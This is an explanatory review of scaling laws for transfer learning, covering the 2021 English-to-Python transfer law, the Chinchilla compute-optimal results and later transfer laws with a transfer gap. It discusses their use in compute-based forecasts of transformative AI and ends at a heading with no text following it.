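# Scaling laws for transfer learning and their use in compute-based forecasts of transformative AI

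## What the laws measure and why a forecast needs them

A scaling law is a formula that relates a machine learning model's performance to its size, the amount of data it learned from, or the computation used to train it. Researchers derive these formulas by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. A scaling law for transfer covers models that learn first from plentiful data and then from data for the task of interest, and it measures how much the first stage helps with the second. These laws come from experiments with fairly small language models, but they are also used in forecasting. Some forecasts of when AI will change the world on a historic scale, above all a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, begin by estimating how much computation it would take to train AI capable of this. That estimate varies widely depending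 on how much of the learning can happen on plentiful data.

### A model that reads the web and then learns Python

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Tokens are words or fragments of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) used a collection of web pages containing 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word, with a vocabulary of 50,257 possible tokens. The model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, and "model size" means the number of parameters. Training compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts every parameter slightly so that the model would have given that token a higher probability.

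Cross-entropy loss, or simply loss, is the average penalty for those probabilities, and lower is better. The penalty for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The penalty is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred, and zero if it gave a probability of one. Guessing uniformly over the whole vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8 per token. Some authors prefer perplexity, which is the same quantity on another scale. A loss of 2 equals a perplexity of 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Researchers measure loss on text kept out of the training data, so that a model cannot score well by memorising.

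*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) tested how much training on English helps a model predict Python code when there is little Python to train on. The researchers first trained models on 24 billion characters of English from web pages, Wikipedia and books. This large initial run on broad data is called pretraining. They then trained the same models further on Python from public GitHub repositories, which is called fine-tuning, and trained other models from scratch on Python alone for comparison. They varied both model size and the amount of Python over four orders of magnitude. With a small, fixed amount of Python, the from-scratch models eventually stopped benefiting from extra parameters, while the pretrained models kept improving with size. Hernandez and colleagues expressed the benefit of pretraining as "effective data transferred", the extra Python that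 a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to do equally well.

### Power laws and the cost of a training run

Most of the formulas in this field are power laws, in which one quantity is proportional to another raised to a fixed exponent. Multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor, whatever the starting value. In the Python experiment, effective data transferred grew with model size to the power 0.38, so ten times the parameters gave 2.4 times as much effective data transferred, and a hundred times the parameters gave 5.8 times as much. Doubling it took a model about six times as large. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, which makes it easy to spot and tempting to extend.

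For loss, the exponents are negative and small. Kaplan and colleagues found that with ample data, doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. At that rate, halving the loss would take a model some 9,000 times larger. The trend held over many orders of magnitude, though they pointed out that it must flatten before loss reaches zero. In *Scaling laws literature review*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Villalobos (2023) describes the usual shape of the full curve. Loss starts at the level of random guessing, follows a power law closely over a long stretch, and then settles on a plateau that more scale does not lower.

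A formula for training from scratch should include that plateau. The standard one, which Rosenfeld and colleagues had introduced by 2020 and which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, made famous, is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, since nobody can know for certain how a sentence will go on. The second term is the penalty for having a model of finite size, and the third the penalty for having trained it on a finite amount of text. A, B and the exponents a and b come from fitting the formula to finished training runs. They belong to a particular kind of model and data, so a fit to web text gives no guarantee about Python.

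The computation needed for training grows with both model size and the amount of data. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Processing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more per parameter. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues derived this approximation by counting operations, leaving out some smaller terms. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 1.4 trillion tokens needs about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

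### How to divide a budget between size and data

Because training compute depends on the product of N and D, a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little data or a small one on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew with compute to the power 0.73 and the best amount of data only to the power 0.27. By their fits, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times as much text. They advised training very large models and stopping well before performance stopped improving. The field largely followed this advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

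Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer from more than 400 training runs, with models of 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best balance in three ways, and all three had model size and data growing in nearly equal proportion. With ten times the compute, the best model would be about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times as much text. By these estimates, Gopher was about four times too large for the compute used to train it. They tested this by training Chinchilla with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its data, using about the same compute. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

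The formula can show where Gopher fell short of Chinchilla if its constants are right, but the ones Hoffmann and colleagues first published were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published graph and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and its constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla used 20. The new fit (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43, b = 0.3658) agrees with the 20. It gives the following results for Gopher and Chinchilla.

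| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Compute by the 6ND rule, in FLOP | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Penalty for finite size (A/N^a) | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for finite data (B/D^b) | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss (L) | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Shrinking a model by 1% and training it on 1% more text leaves the compute unchanged. For Gopher, that change would have lowered the data penalty by almost three times as much as it raised the size penalty. For Chinchilla, the two effects nearly cancel, which means it is close to the optimum. The two models' predicted losses differ by less than 0.03, but their scores on the exam differ by more than seven points, so small differences in loss can matter a good deal when most of the remaining loss is irreducible.

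To find out why the earlier exponent had been so far off, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result on a newer set of web text and then corrected its set-up one step at a time. Their reproduction gave an exponent for model size of 0.84 (Kaplan and colleagues' own figure was 0.88 before an adjustment brought it to 0.73). Counting the computation in the model's last layer, which the 2020 work had left out, lowered the reproduced exponent to 0.71. Shortening the warmup, an opening phase of training in which the parameters change only slightly, lowered it to 0.60, because the original warmup had been too long for small models. Tuning the training settings separately for each model size lowered it to 0.50, in line with Chinchilla. The schedule for shrinking the parameter changes towards the end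 of training, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed for the discrepancy, turned out to matter little.

The biased exponent in that reproduction came from a line with an R² of 0.999, so a close fit did not rule out a faulty set-up. A small error in an exponent also matters more the further a forecast extrapolates. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.73 implies a model 155 times larger, while an exponent of 0.50 implies one 32 times larger. The transfer experiments of 2021 predate these corrections and used the same 3,000-step warmup.

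Developers still use laws of this kind to plan large training runs from small ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that refitting with corrected parameter counts barely changed the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. But many models are now trained on far more tokens than that, because a smaller model takes less compute each time it is used, and the Chinchilla optimum counts only training compute.

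In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that developers compare theirs as a basis for shared safety standards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. They plot loss against release date, which shows how fast it fell but not why. A scaling law would plot it against model size, data or compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), considers loss an excellent research tool that helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it is independent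 of the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems.

### Why the forecast turns on transfer

In this literature, transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The definition leaves open how the system works and whether it resembles a human mind. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's report for lay readers, Karnofsky defines it more loosely as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". He concentrates on one route to that future, through systems that can automate essentially all the human work of advancing science and technology.

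Work of that sort takes a long time. A person can tell a cat from a dog in a second, while a logic puzzle may take minutes and a scientific paper months. A model that learns by trial and error needs a great many tries, and longer tries use more computation. For a model that runs at the same speed, a million tries at an hour-long task use 3,600 times as much computation as a million tries at a one-second task. Karnofsky estimated that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take days, weeks or months would have cost around a million trillion dollars when he wrote, far more than all the wealth in the world. If transformative AI requires this kind of training, it has to wait for computation to become enormously cheaper.

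The assumption may be too pessimistic. Some long tasks break down into short ones. For example, a model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write an essay by doing so repeatedly, without a million practice essays. Karnofsky considers it crucial whether the hardest and most important tasks also break down this way, and reports that technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis.

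Transfer could also reduce the number of long attempts a model needs to learn a task, even when the task can't be split into shorter ones. Hernandez and colleagues contrast people, who constantly rely on transfer, with systems that learned from scratch, such as OpenAI Five, which played over 10,000 years' worth of the video game Dota, and AlphaZero, which played 140 million games of Go. They also cite a robot hand that learned to solve a Rubik's cube by training in simulation before it handled a real one, where real-world data is far more expensive than simulated data. A forecaster would like to know whether research or running a company can be learned the same way. If the decisive tasks are long and their data is expensive, the compute required depends on how much a model can learn from cheap data first. If almost everything carries over, the total is close to the compute for pretraining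 alone, but if almost nothing does, the model still needs nearly all the long attempts.

The Python experiment does not directly give an answer between those extremes, though a transfer law is the natural place to look for one. Task data was scarce in that experiment, but the task was not long, and training on a token of Python takes the same 6N FLOP as training on a token of English. In the forecast, a single example may require running the model for the equivalent of days. The law can at most give the number of such examples that pretraining saves, so the forecast needs a separate estimate of the compute each example takes.

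## The 2021 law for transfer from English text to Python

Hernandez and colleagues used characters of Python as the unit for measuring the benefit of pretraining on English text. In their experiments, they could estimate this benefit with a short formula from only the model's size and the amount of Python available for fine-tuning. One later calculation of AI timelines uses this formula, so it matters how they arrived at it and where it fails.

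### The training runs

All the models were transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. The researchers trained some from scratch, pretrained some on English text, and pretrained others on an equal mix of English text and code in languages other than Python, mainly C, Java, JavaScript and C++. Those languages are closer to Python than English is, so comparing the two pretrained sets shows how much the choice of pretraining data matters.

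The Python collection held 22 billion characters, and the researchers set aside 3% of it to measure loss. They trained on subsets of the rest, the smallest containing 100,000 tokens. A model trained on a small subset goes through the same files repeatedly and eventually starts to memorise them. Its loss on the training data keeps falling, but its loss on the held-out Python begins to rise. The researchers stopped every run when the held-out loss was lowest (early stopping), so a from-scratch model did not do worse in the comparison merely because it had trained for too long.

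On large Python datasets, the best stopping point came after one to ten epochs, whether or not the model had been pretrained. On the smallest dataset, pretrained models reached their best stopping point in a fifth to a half as many epochs as models trained from scratch.

### Reading the gain off two curves

Hernandez and colleagues illustrate their measure with a 40-million-parameter model. They plot its loss on held-out Python against the amount of Python it trained on, both for a version trained from scratch and for one pretrained on English. When Python is scarce, the pretrained version has a far lower loss.

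Suppose the pretrained model fine-tunes on 300,000 characters of Python. To find out what the pretraining was worth, note the loss it reaches, then follow the from-scratch curve towards larger amounts of Python until it comes down to the same loss. The amount of Python at that point is the total effective data, D_E. Part of it is the fine-tuning data that the pretrained model really had, D_F. The remainder is the effective data transferred, D_T:

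D_E = D_F + D_T

In this example D_T is roughly 1,000 times D_F, or some 300 million characters.

The method needs a from-scratch curve for every model size. No run has exactly the loss to be matched, so the researchers interpolated between neighbouring runs. This works well where the from-scratch curve is steep, but where it has nearly levelled off, a tiny difference in loss corresponds to an enormous difference in data, and the estimate becomes unreliable. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) still uses the same general approach to compare training methods. It fits a power law to the loss of one reference method and calculates how many data points that method would need to match each of the others.

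Hernandez and colleagues fitted their formula only to cases where Python was scarce, because pretraining is most useful in practice there. They defined scarcity relative to model size. For each size they estimated D(N), the amount of Python that brings a model of N parameters within 1% of the loss it would reach with unlimited Python. A model is in the low-data regime when its fine-tuning set is at most a tenth of D(N). D(N) grows with model size, so a dataset that is ample for a small model can be scarce for a large one. On web text, Kaplan and colleagues had found that a model eight times larger needs about five times the data to avoid a penalty.

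The boundary of the regime is approximate. The researchers estimated D(N) by finding where results with part of the Python collection began to differ from results with all of it. They used a threshold of 1% for models trained from scratch but 5% for fine-tuned models, whose results were noisier, and they describe the difference as a judgement call.

### The formula and its exponents

For models pretrained on English text, the law is

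D_T = 1.9 × 10^4 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

with both amounts of data in characters. N leaves out the parameters that encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. For models pretrained on the mix of text and other code, it is

D_T = 2.1 × 10^5 × D_F^0.096 × N^0.38

The power of D_F is the data exponent and the power of N is the size exponent. The coefficient k sets the overall level.

The researchers tried several ways of plotting the data before reaching this form. Plotting D_T directly gave noisy lines. They then plotted the share of the effective data that came from transfer, D_T/(D_F + D_T), on axes that stretch out the values near zero and one. For each amount of Python, the points for different model sizes fell on a nearly straight line, and all the lines had about the same slope, 0.38. The researchers fixed the slope at that value, estimated for each amount of Python the model size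 at which half the effective data comes from transfer, and fitted a second curve through those estimates. The resulting formula fits the low-data runs well over four orders of magnitude in model size and three in fine-tuning data. This fit is weaker evidence for the formula than it would be if they had chosen the form before plotting the data. Individual predictions can also be some way off. For the 40-million-parameter model with 300,000 characters, the formula gives 142 million characters of transfer, about half the rough figure from the curves.

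Hernandez and colleagues interpret the data exponent as a measure of how close the pretraining data is to the task, with a smaller exponent meaning closer. It fell from 0.18 to 0.096 when half the pretraining data was code. If the exponent were zero, the transfer would be the same however much Python the model saw in fine-tuning, so pretraining would already have contributed all it could. With a larger exponent, more of the benefit appears only as the model gets examples of the task. The measure also depends on the direction of transfer, because English could help with Python more than Python helps with English.

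The size exponent was 0.38 for both kinds of pretraining. The researchers concluded that it seems to depend only on the model's design and the target, here transformers and Python, and suggested that it reflects how well that design generalises on that target. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from one design, one target and two pretraining sets, one of which is half the same kind of text as the other.

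Including code in the pretraining data raised k elevenfold but lowered the data exponent, so the advantage shrinks as the amount of Python grows. By the two formulas, a model pretrained on the mix gets 11 times as much transfer as one pretrained on text when there is a single character of Python, 3.8 times as much with 300,000 characters and 2.4 times as much with 100 million. Hernandez and colleagues considered even the elevenfold gain modest, given that half of the pretraining data was code, and took it as a sign that developers should train on data from the task itself when they can get it.

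### Why the multiplier falls as data grows

Another way to express the benefit is to ask by how much pretraining multiplies the Python that a developer actually has. The multiplier is the total effective data divided by the fine-tuning data, (D_F + D_T)/D_F. In the low-data regime D_T is much larger than D_F, so the D_F on top makes little difference and the multiplier is close to D_T/D_F. Dividing the formula by D_F lowers the data exponent by one, from 0.18 to −0.82:

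multiplier ≈ 1.9 × 10^4 × N^0.38 / D_F^0.82

Ten times as much Python therefore divides the multiplier by about 6.6. The effective data transferred still increases, but only by a factor of 1.5, while the Python data increases by a factor of 10. The formula for English pretraining gives these values for two model sizes.

| Python for fine-tuning (characters) | Transfer, 40 million parameters | Multiplier | Transfer, 400 million parameters | Multiplier |
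|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 142 million | 476 | 342 million | 1,139 |
| 3 million | 215 million | 73 | 517 million | 173 |
| 30 million | 326 million | 12 | 782 million | 27 |

Hernandez and colleagues summarise the two exponents by saying that a model ten times larger increases transfer about as much as a hundred times more fine-tuning data. Each change only slightly more than doubles transfer, so this does not mean that a tenfold larger model gets a hundred times more out of its data. Starting from 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, a tenfold increase in model size raises transfer from 142 million to 342 million characters, a factor of 2.4. A hundredfold increase in Python raises it to 326 million, a factor of 2.3. The effects are similar because the size exponent is about twice the data exponent.

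The equivalence also holds only for effective data, which compares a model with models of the same size trained from scratch. A larger model usually reaches a lower loss from the same amount of data, so the tenfold larger model should have the lower loss. A developer's choice depends on what each option costs. Hernandez and colleagues had in mind data that is expensive to collect, such as people's judgements of what makes a good summary. They propose a cheap test before paying for more of it: fine-tuning a model on 1% and on 10% of the existing data, fine-tuning models of several sizes on all of it, and comparing the gains.

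Pretraining saves compute as well as data if the compute used for pretraining itself is not counted. With 300 million characters of Python, fine-tuned models reached a lower loss than from-scratch models for the same training compute, and the gap widened with model size. With about 30 times more Python, the best loss for a given amount of compute was similar for both, although fine-tuned models stayed close to that best loss for more of their training. Leaving out pretraining compute suits a developer who starts from an existing model, but a forecast of the compute needed to build the first system of its kind has to include it.

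### The wall that from-scratch models hit

When models grow but the amount of Python data stays fixed, the loss of models trained from scratch levels off, while the loss of pretrained models keeps falling, though more slowly than it would with unlimited data.

The flat stretch follows from the formula that Kaplan and colleagues had fitted to models trained from scratch on web text. It is an older relative of the Chinchilla formula, without a term for irreducible loss:

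L = [(N_c/N)^0.74 + D_c/D]^0.103

N_c and D_c are constants, with fitted values of 6.4 × 10^13 parameters and 1.8 × 10^13 tokens. The first term inside the brackets accounts for the model's limited size and the second for the limited amount of data. Growing the model shrinks only the first term, so the loss levels off when the amount of data is fixed. With a billion tokens of web text, the formula gives a loss of 2.96 for a model with 100 million parameters, 2.79 for one billion, 2.75 for ten billion and 2.74 for an infinitely large model.

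Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model follows the same formula with its effective data in place of D. In the low-data regime that means

L ≈ [(N_c/N)^0.74 + D_c/(k × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38)]^0.103

N now appears in both terms. A larger model benefits more from its pretraining, so the penalty for scarce data shrinks as the model grows, even with no additional Python. For very large models the second term dominates, and loss is proportional to N^−0.039, where 0.039 is 0.38 × 0.103. With unlimited data the exponent would be −0.076. Ten times the parameters would thus lower the loss by about 9% for a pretrained model short of Python and by 16% for a model with unlimited data. A model trained from scratch whose loss is already limited by data would gain nothing.

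These percentages use exponents fitted to web text and may not hold for Python. The researchers tried to fit the formula of Kaplan and colleagues to their own from-scratch Python runs, but the fit was too poor to use. They suspect that more careful tuning would have fixed it. The combined formula therefore remains a suggestion, though the experiment did establish the law for D_T. That law gives an amount of data, and converting it to a loss still requires a from-scratch curve for a model of the right size.

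### Extrapolating to GPT-3 and a few lines of code

GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced the year before, could often do a task after seeing only a few examples in its prompt (few-shot) or none at all (zero-shot). Hernandez and colleagues used their law to estimate how much Python such a model would in effect have learned from English. With zero characters of fine-tuning data, the formula would predict no transfer, because zero to any positive power is zero, so they used one character instead. This reduces the estimate to k × N^0.38. For 175 billion parameters it comes to 3.7 × 10^8 characters (3.6 × 10^8 with the rounded coefficients), which is under 2% of the Python they had collected from GitHub.

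They then allowed the model 300 characters of examples, a few lines of code. By the formula, this multiplies the effective data by 300^0.18, or 2.8, bringing it to about a billion characters. The few lines of code therefore help as much as adding more than 600 million characters to the training data of a from-scratch model of that size. The researchers thought this made it unsurprising that GPT-3 scored 10 to 15 points higher with examples than without on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. For a model pretrained on the mix of text and code, the estimate is 4.1 × 10^9 characters without examples, and 300 characters of examples multiply it by only 1.7. With examples, the mixed model therefore has about seven times as much effective data as the text model. Before running the experiments, the researchers had guessed that it would have more than ten times as much.

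Hernandez and colleagues call these estimates speculative. The estimates extrapolate the law to models two orders of magnitude larger, and fine-tuning datasets five orders of magnitude smaller, than the data covers. They also treat characters in a prompt as if the model had trained on them, although a prompt does not change the model's parameters.

Later work gives a reason to doubt that the law extends down to very small datasets. In *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 30 language models on translation, summarisation and instruction-following, with as few as 200 samples. On small sets the loss fell slowly at first, then settled into the steeper straight line of a power law. They call the slow stretch the pre-power phase, and they argue that the 2021 experiment could not have revealed it because its smallest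 sample, about 10^5, was already past it. They suggest that pretraining has already given the model the equivalent of some task data, so the first few real samples add little. If Python behaves the same way, extending the straight line down to one character understates a model's ability before fine-tuning and overstates what the first 300 characters add, so the 2.8-fold gain would be too high.

### Checking for stray Python in the English text

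Web pages contain programming tutorials and snippets of code, so some of the apparent transfer from English might come from Python that the models had already trained on. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as from-scratch models trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text collection, or roughly 72 million characters. Nobody had counted how much Python the collection contained.

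The researchers added a known amount of Python, another 0.3%, to the English text and pretrained again, rather than searching the text for stray Python already in it. If the models' skill had come only from that stray Python, doubling the amount should have doubled the effective data. The effective data rose 4.5-fold instead, and the researchers concluded that most of what they had measured was transfer from English.

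The result shows that effective data reflects more than the amount of Python in the text. But the added Python raised the effective data by 3.5 times its own volume, so each added character was worth about 3.5 characters of Python to a model not pretrained on English. Stray snippets in the original text may have had the same multiplied effect. If so, stray Python making up about 0.09% of the text would have been enough to produce the original skill. Most of the effect would still come from the English around the snippets, but a model might not get the same benefit from text with no trace of the task. This matters when a forecaster applies the law to a task that leaves few traces on the web.

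### When pretraining made small models worse

Pretraining could do harm when Python was plentiful. With more than about 100 million characters of Python, models with about a million parameters reached a lower loss when trained from scratch than when pretrained. The small pretrained models did not catch up even with 10 or 100 times D(N), so their effective data transferred, as the law defines it, was negative.

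Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification. They describe pretraining as a bad starting point from which the parameters cannot fully recover, and suggest that a small model's weights may saturate and stop absorbing new information. They did not try to fix the problem by changing the training settings, and they left open whether large models would behave differently.

Two later projects trained much larger models on much more code, and their results differ on how much pretraining helps at that scale. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) built OpenAI's Codex by fine-tuning GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters on 159 gigabytes of Python, about five times as much as the transfer experiment had. They were surprised that starting from a pretrained model gave no better final result than starting from scratch, possibly because the Python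 dataset was so large. Pretraining did make training converge faster, and they found no harm from it.

*Code Llama* (2023), Meta's report on its programming models, describes a clear benefit from pretraining. Meta took a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on 2 trillion tokens, 80 billion of them code, and trained it on 500 billion more, mostly code in many languages. An identical model trained from scratch on the same 500 billion tokens ended with a loss that the pretrained model had reached about halfway through, with 240 billion fewer tokens. This gap grew over the course of training.

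A saving of 240 billion tokens is far more than the 2021 law would give. For that model size and amount of code, either version of the formula yields around 15 billion characters, or about 5 billion tokens at three characters per token. This is not a fair test of the law, because this much code is far outside the low-data regime. But it shows how much the benefit can depend on factors the formula omits, including the amount of pretraining data and how much of it was code. Harm from pretraining is not confined to tiny models either, since *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports it in a model with a billion parameters.

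### Where the authors drew the limits

The law fits badly once Python is no longer scarce (above a tenth of D(N)), and the fit is worse for models pretrained on a mix of text and code than for those pretrained on text alone. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this partly to their method, because the loss curves nearly coincide in that region and interpolating between them magnifies errors. They also think that training settings matter more when data is plentiful, and they had done little tuning. Their graph of this region includes only runs with positive transfer, so it omits the cases of ossification.

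The lack of tuning affects the low-data results too. The researchers took their settings from earlier work on training from scratch on English. They tried other learning rates (the size of the parameter adjustments) only for a handful of large models on small datasets, and saw no improvement. On the smallest datasets, training ended before the warmup did, so the models trained entirely at reduced learning rates. The warmup lasted 3,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, or 1.6 billion tokens in all, which is more than 15,000 passes through a dataset of 100,000 tokens. The researchers acknowledge that this could distort the results. The reduced rates may have affected from-scratch and pretrained models by different amounts, which would change the exponents.

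"Scaling Laws for Transfer" measured transfer to only one target. It argues that English and Python are far enough apart to represent the distant pairs that will matter in future, although Python files contain English comments and function names, and it acknowledges that other pairs, such as English and mathematics, could be further apart. When it was written, it was not yet known whether other pairs follow a power law at all. The paper also tested only models that learn by predicting the next token, so it was unclear whether the findings would carry over to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the outcomes of its own attempts. A model would most naturally learn a long task through reinforcement learning.

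The formula also has no term for the amount of pretraining data. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) points out that the 2021 study did not explore how that amount affects transfer. Any effect it had is included in the fitted constants, mainly k, so the law cannot be used to predict how much a model would gain from pretraining on ten times as much English text.

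## Laws that include the amount of pretraining data and a limit to transfer

Other transfer laws include the amount of pretraining data, and some also include a limit on what pretraining can achieve. The first of these came from image recognition, six months after the Python experiment.

### A law from computer-generated images

Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, pretrained networks on computer-generated pictures and fine-tuned them on photographs. People have to label photographs by hand, but rendering software can label any number of pictures automatically because the contents of each scene are already specified. Rendered scenes differ from photographs, though, and the researchers wanted a way to tell when rendering more of them would stop helping.

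They pretrained on 1,000 to 64,000 rendered images and fine-tuned on 1% of each of three standard photograph collections, or roughly 12,000, 1,000 and 200 images. In a preliminary experiment, the error had fallen along a straight line on logarithmic axes as the number of photographs grew, however much pretraining the network had. The error had also fallen at first as the number of rendered images grew, but then it levelled off.

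In the notation of later work on text, the law they proposed is

L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

where p is the amount of pretraining and f the amount of fine-tuning data. E is the irreducible loss, which Mikami and colleagues took to be zero for simplicity. The pretraining term, A × p^−α, shrinks towards zero as pretraining grows. G stays the same however much pretraining data a developer adds, and it is known as the transfer gap. The factor f^−β multiplies both, so task data reduces whatever pretraining has left over.

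Three limiting cases led the researchers to this form. With unlimited task data, only E should remain, because even a badly pretrained network could learn the task from enough examples. With unlimited pretraining, the loss should be G × f^−β + E, which is an ordinary power law in task data. With no pretraining at all, it should again be a power law in task data, as for any model trained from scratch. (For this last case the exact formula uses p + 1 in place of p, since zero to a negative power is infinite.)

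The first case rules out a formula that adds separate penalties for limited pretraining and limited task data, as the Chinchilla formula adds its penalties. Under such a formula, poor pretraining would leave a loss that no amount of task data could remove. Mikami and colleagues thought this appropriate when part of the network stays frozen during fine-tuning, but they retrained the whole network, so pretraining only provided a starting point. They also derived a bound of the same multiplicative form, though for a simple two-layer network and under conditions that their experiments did not meet.

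A developer can use an estimate of the gap to decide whether to render more pictures or different ones. If the gap alone keeps the error above the target, more pictures of the same kind will not help. In the experiments, putting several objects in each picture and varying the lighting and background reduced the gap. Adding surface textures to the objects increased it, perhaps because the networks learned to recognise textures instead of shapes. Larger networks had smaller gaps, and the gap fell roughly as a power law in network size. Because the fits were unstable, the researchers fixed the constant in front of the pretraining term at one value throughout, which may have biased the other estimates.

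### Fitting the same law to text

In *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Barnett, then at Epoch AI, applied this law to a language model. Because pretraining the same model for many different lengths of time would have been expensive, Barnett used Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints (copies saved throughout training). The experiment used 15 checkpoints of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, from step 256 to step 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the pretraining ranged from about 0.5 billion to 300 billion tokens.

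Barnett fine-tuned every checkpoint on ten different amounts of text from each of five datasets, for a total of 750 runs. Two datasets, a set of mathematics papers and a statistics textbook, were newer than Pythia's training data. The third, the emails of the energy company Enron, was part of that training data. The fourth, the genome of a house cat, was included as an example of data very unlike ordinary text. The fifth, an encyclopedia of biographies from an invented world, was generated with GPT-3.5 so that Pythia could not have seen its contents.

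The fine-tuning text ranged from 10 to 1,100 tokens, or less than two pages, while the smallest dataset in the Python experiment had 100,000 tokens. All 750 runs together took about 4.8 × 10^16 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used to train Meta's Llama 3 70B.

The table gives the fitted constants, with p in steps and f in tokens. The last column gives the value of the pretraining term at the final checkpoint.

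| Dataset | A | G (transfer gap) | α | β | E | A × p^−α at 143,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 284.8 | 2.570 | 0.730 | 0.123 | 0.538 | 0.049 |
| Mathematics papers | 318.0 | 0.166 | 0.756 | 0.059 | 1.758 | 0.040 |
| Statistics textbook | 177.3 | 1.305 | 0.627 | 0.126 | 1.367 | 0.104 |
| Enron emails | 181.5 | 0.595 | 0.611 | 0.159 | 1.373 | 0.129 |
| House cat genome | 43.6 | 0.548 | 0.718 | 0.228 | 2.677 | 0.009 |

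The pretraining exponent α varies little between datasets, but the largest transfer gap is 15 times the smallest. Barnett took this to mean that pretraining lowers the loss at a similar rate across datasets and that the gap reflects how close the pretraining data is to the task.

The cat genome does not fit that interpretation well. Barnett had expected it to have a large gap, but the estimate was only 0.548. The proposed explanation is that the genome has little structure for a model to learn, as its high irreducible loss suggests. In the extreme case of a dataset of random digits, a model needs to learn only that the digits are random, and after that neither pretraining nor task data can improve its predictions. A small gap can therefore mean either that pretraining has taught the model nearly everything useful or that there was little to learn.

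Another difficulty with the genome estimate is that the fit has to separate the irreducible loss, E, from the gap using at most 1,100 tokens of DNA. Any pattern that takes more data than that to learn would probably be counted in E, as if it could never be learned. The genome results were also the most erratic of the five. The Enron emails have a slightly larger gap than the genome even though Pythia had trained on them, so the gap is not a simple measure of how unfamiliar a dataset is.

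### What more pretraining could still buy

For the fictional encyclopedia, the bracketed sum in the formula is 0.05 + 2.57 at the last checkpoint. Unlimited further pretraining could remove only the 0.05, less than 2% of the total. For the mathematics papers, the sum is 0.04 + 0.17, so unlimited further pretraining could remove about a fifth of it.

Both gains are small in terms of loss. With 1,100 tokens of task data, the formula gives a loss of 1.64 for the encyclopedia and 1.89 for the mathematics papers. Unlimited pretraining would lower these losses by about 0.02 and 0.03, respectively. Ten times as much task data would lower the encyclopedia loss by 0.27 but the mathematics loss by only 0.02. Matching unlimited pretraining would therefore take 17% more text for the encyclopedia but about 40 times as much for the mathematics papers.

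These figures depend on how well the law fits the data. The 95% confidence interval for the mathematics gap is 0.00 to 0.17, so there may be no gap, and the point estimate is at the upper end of the interval. Barnett also fitted the law to the smaller encyclopedia runs and used it to predict the larger ones. The typical error was about 0.13, six times the gain that the formula predicts from unlimited pretraining.

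The same test compared five versions of the formula. Dropping E made almost no difference to the predictions, but adding an adjustable offset to p made them much worse. All five versions included a term for the gap, so the comparison did not test whether a gap exists.

### Where the formula stops working

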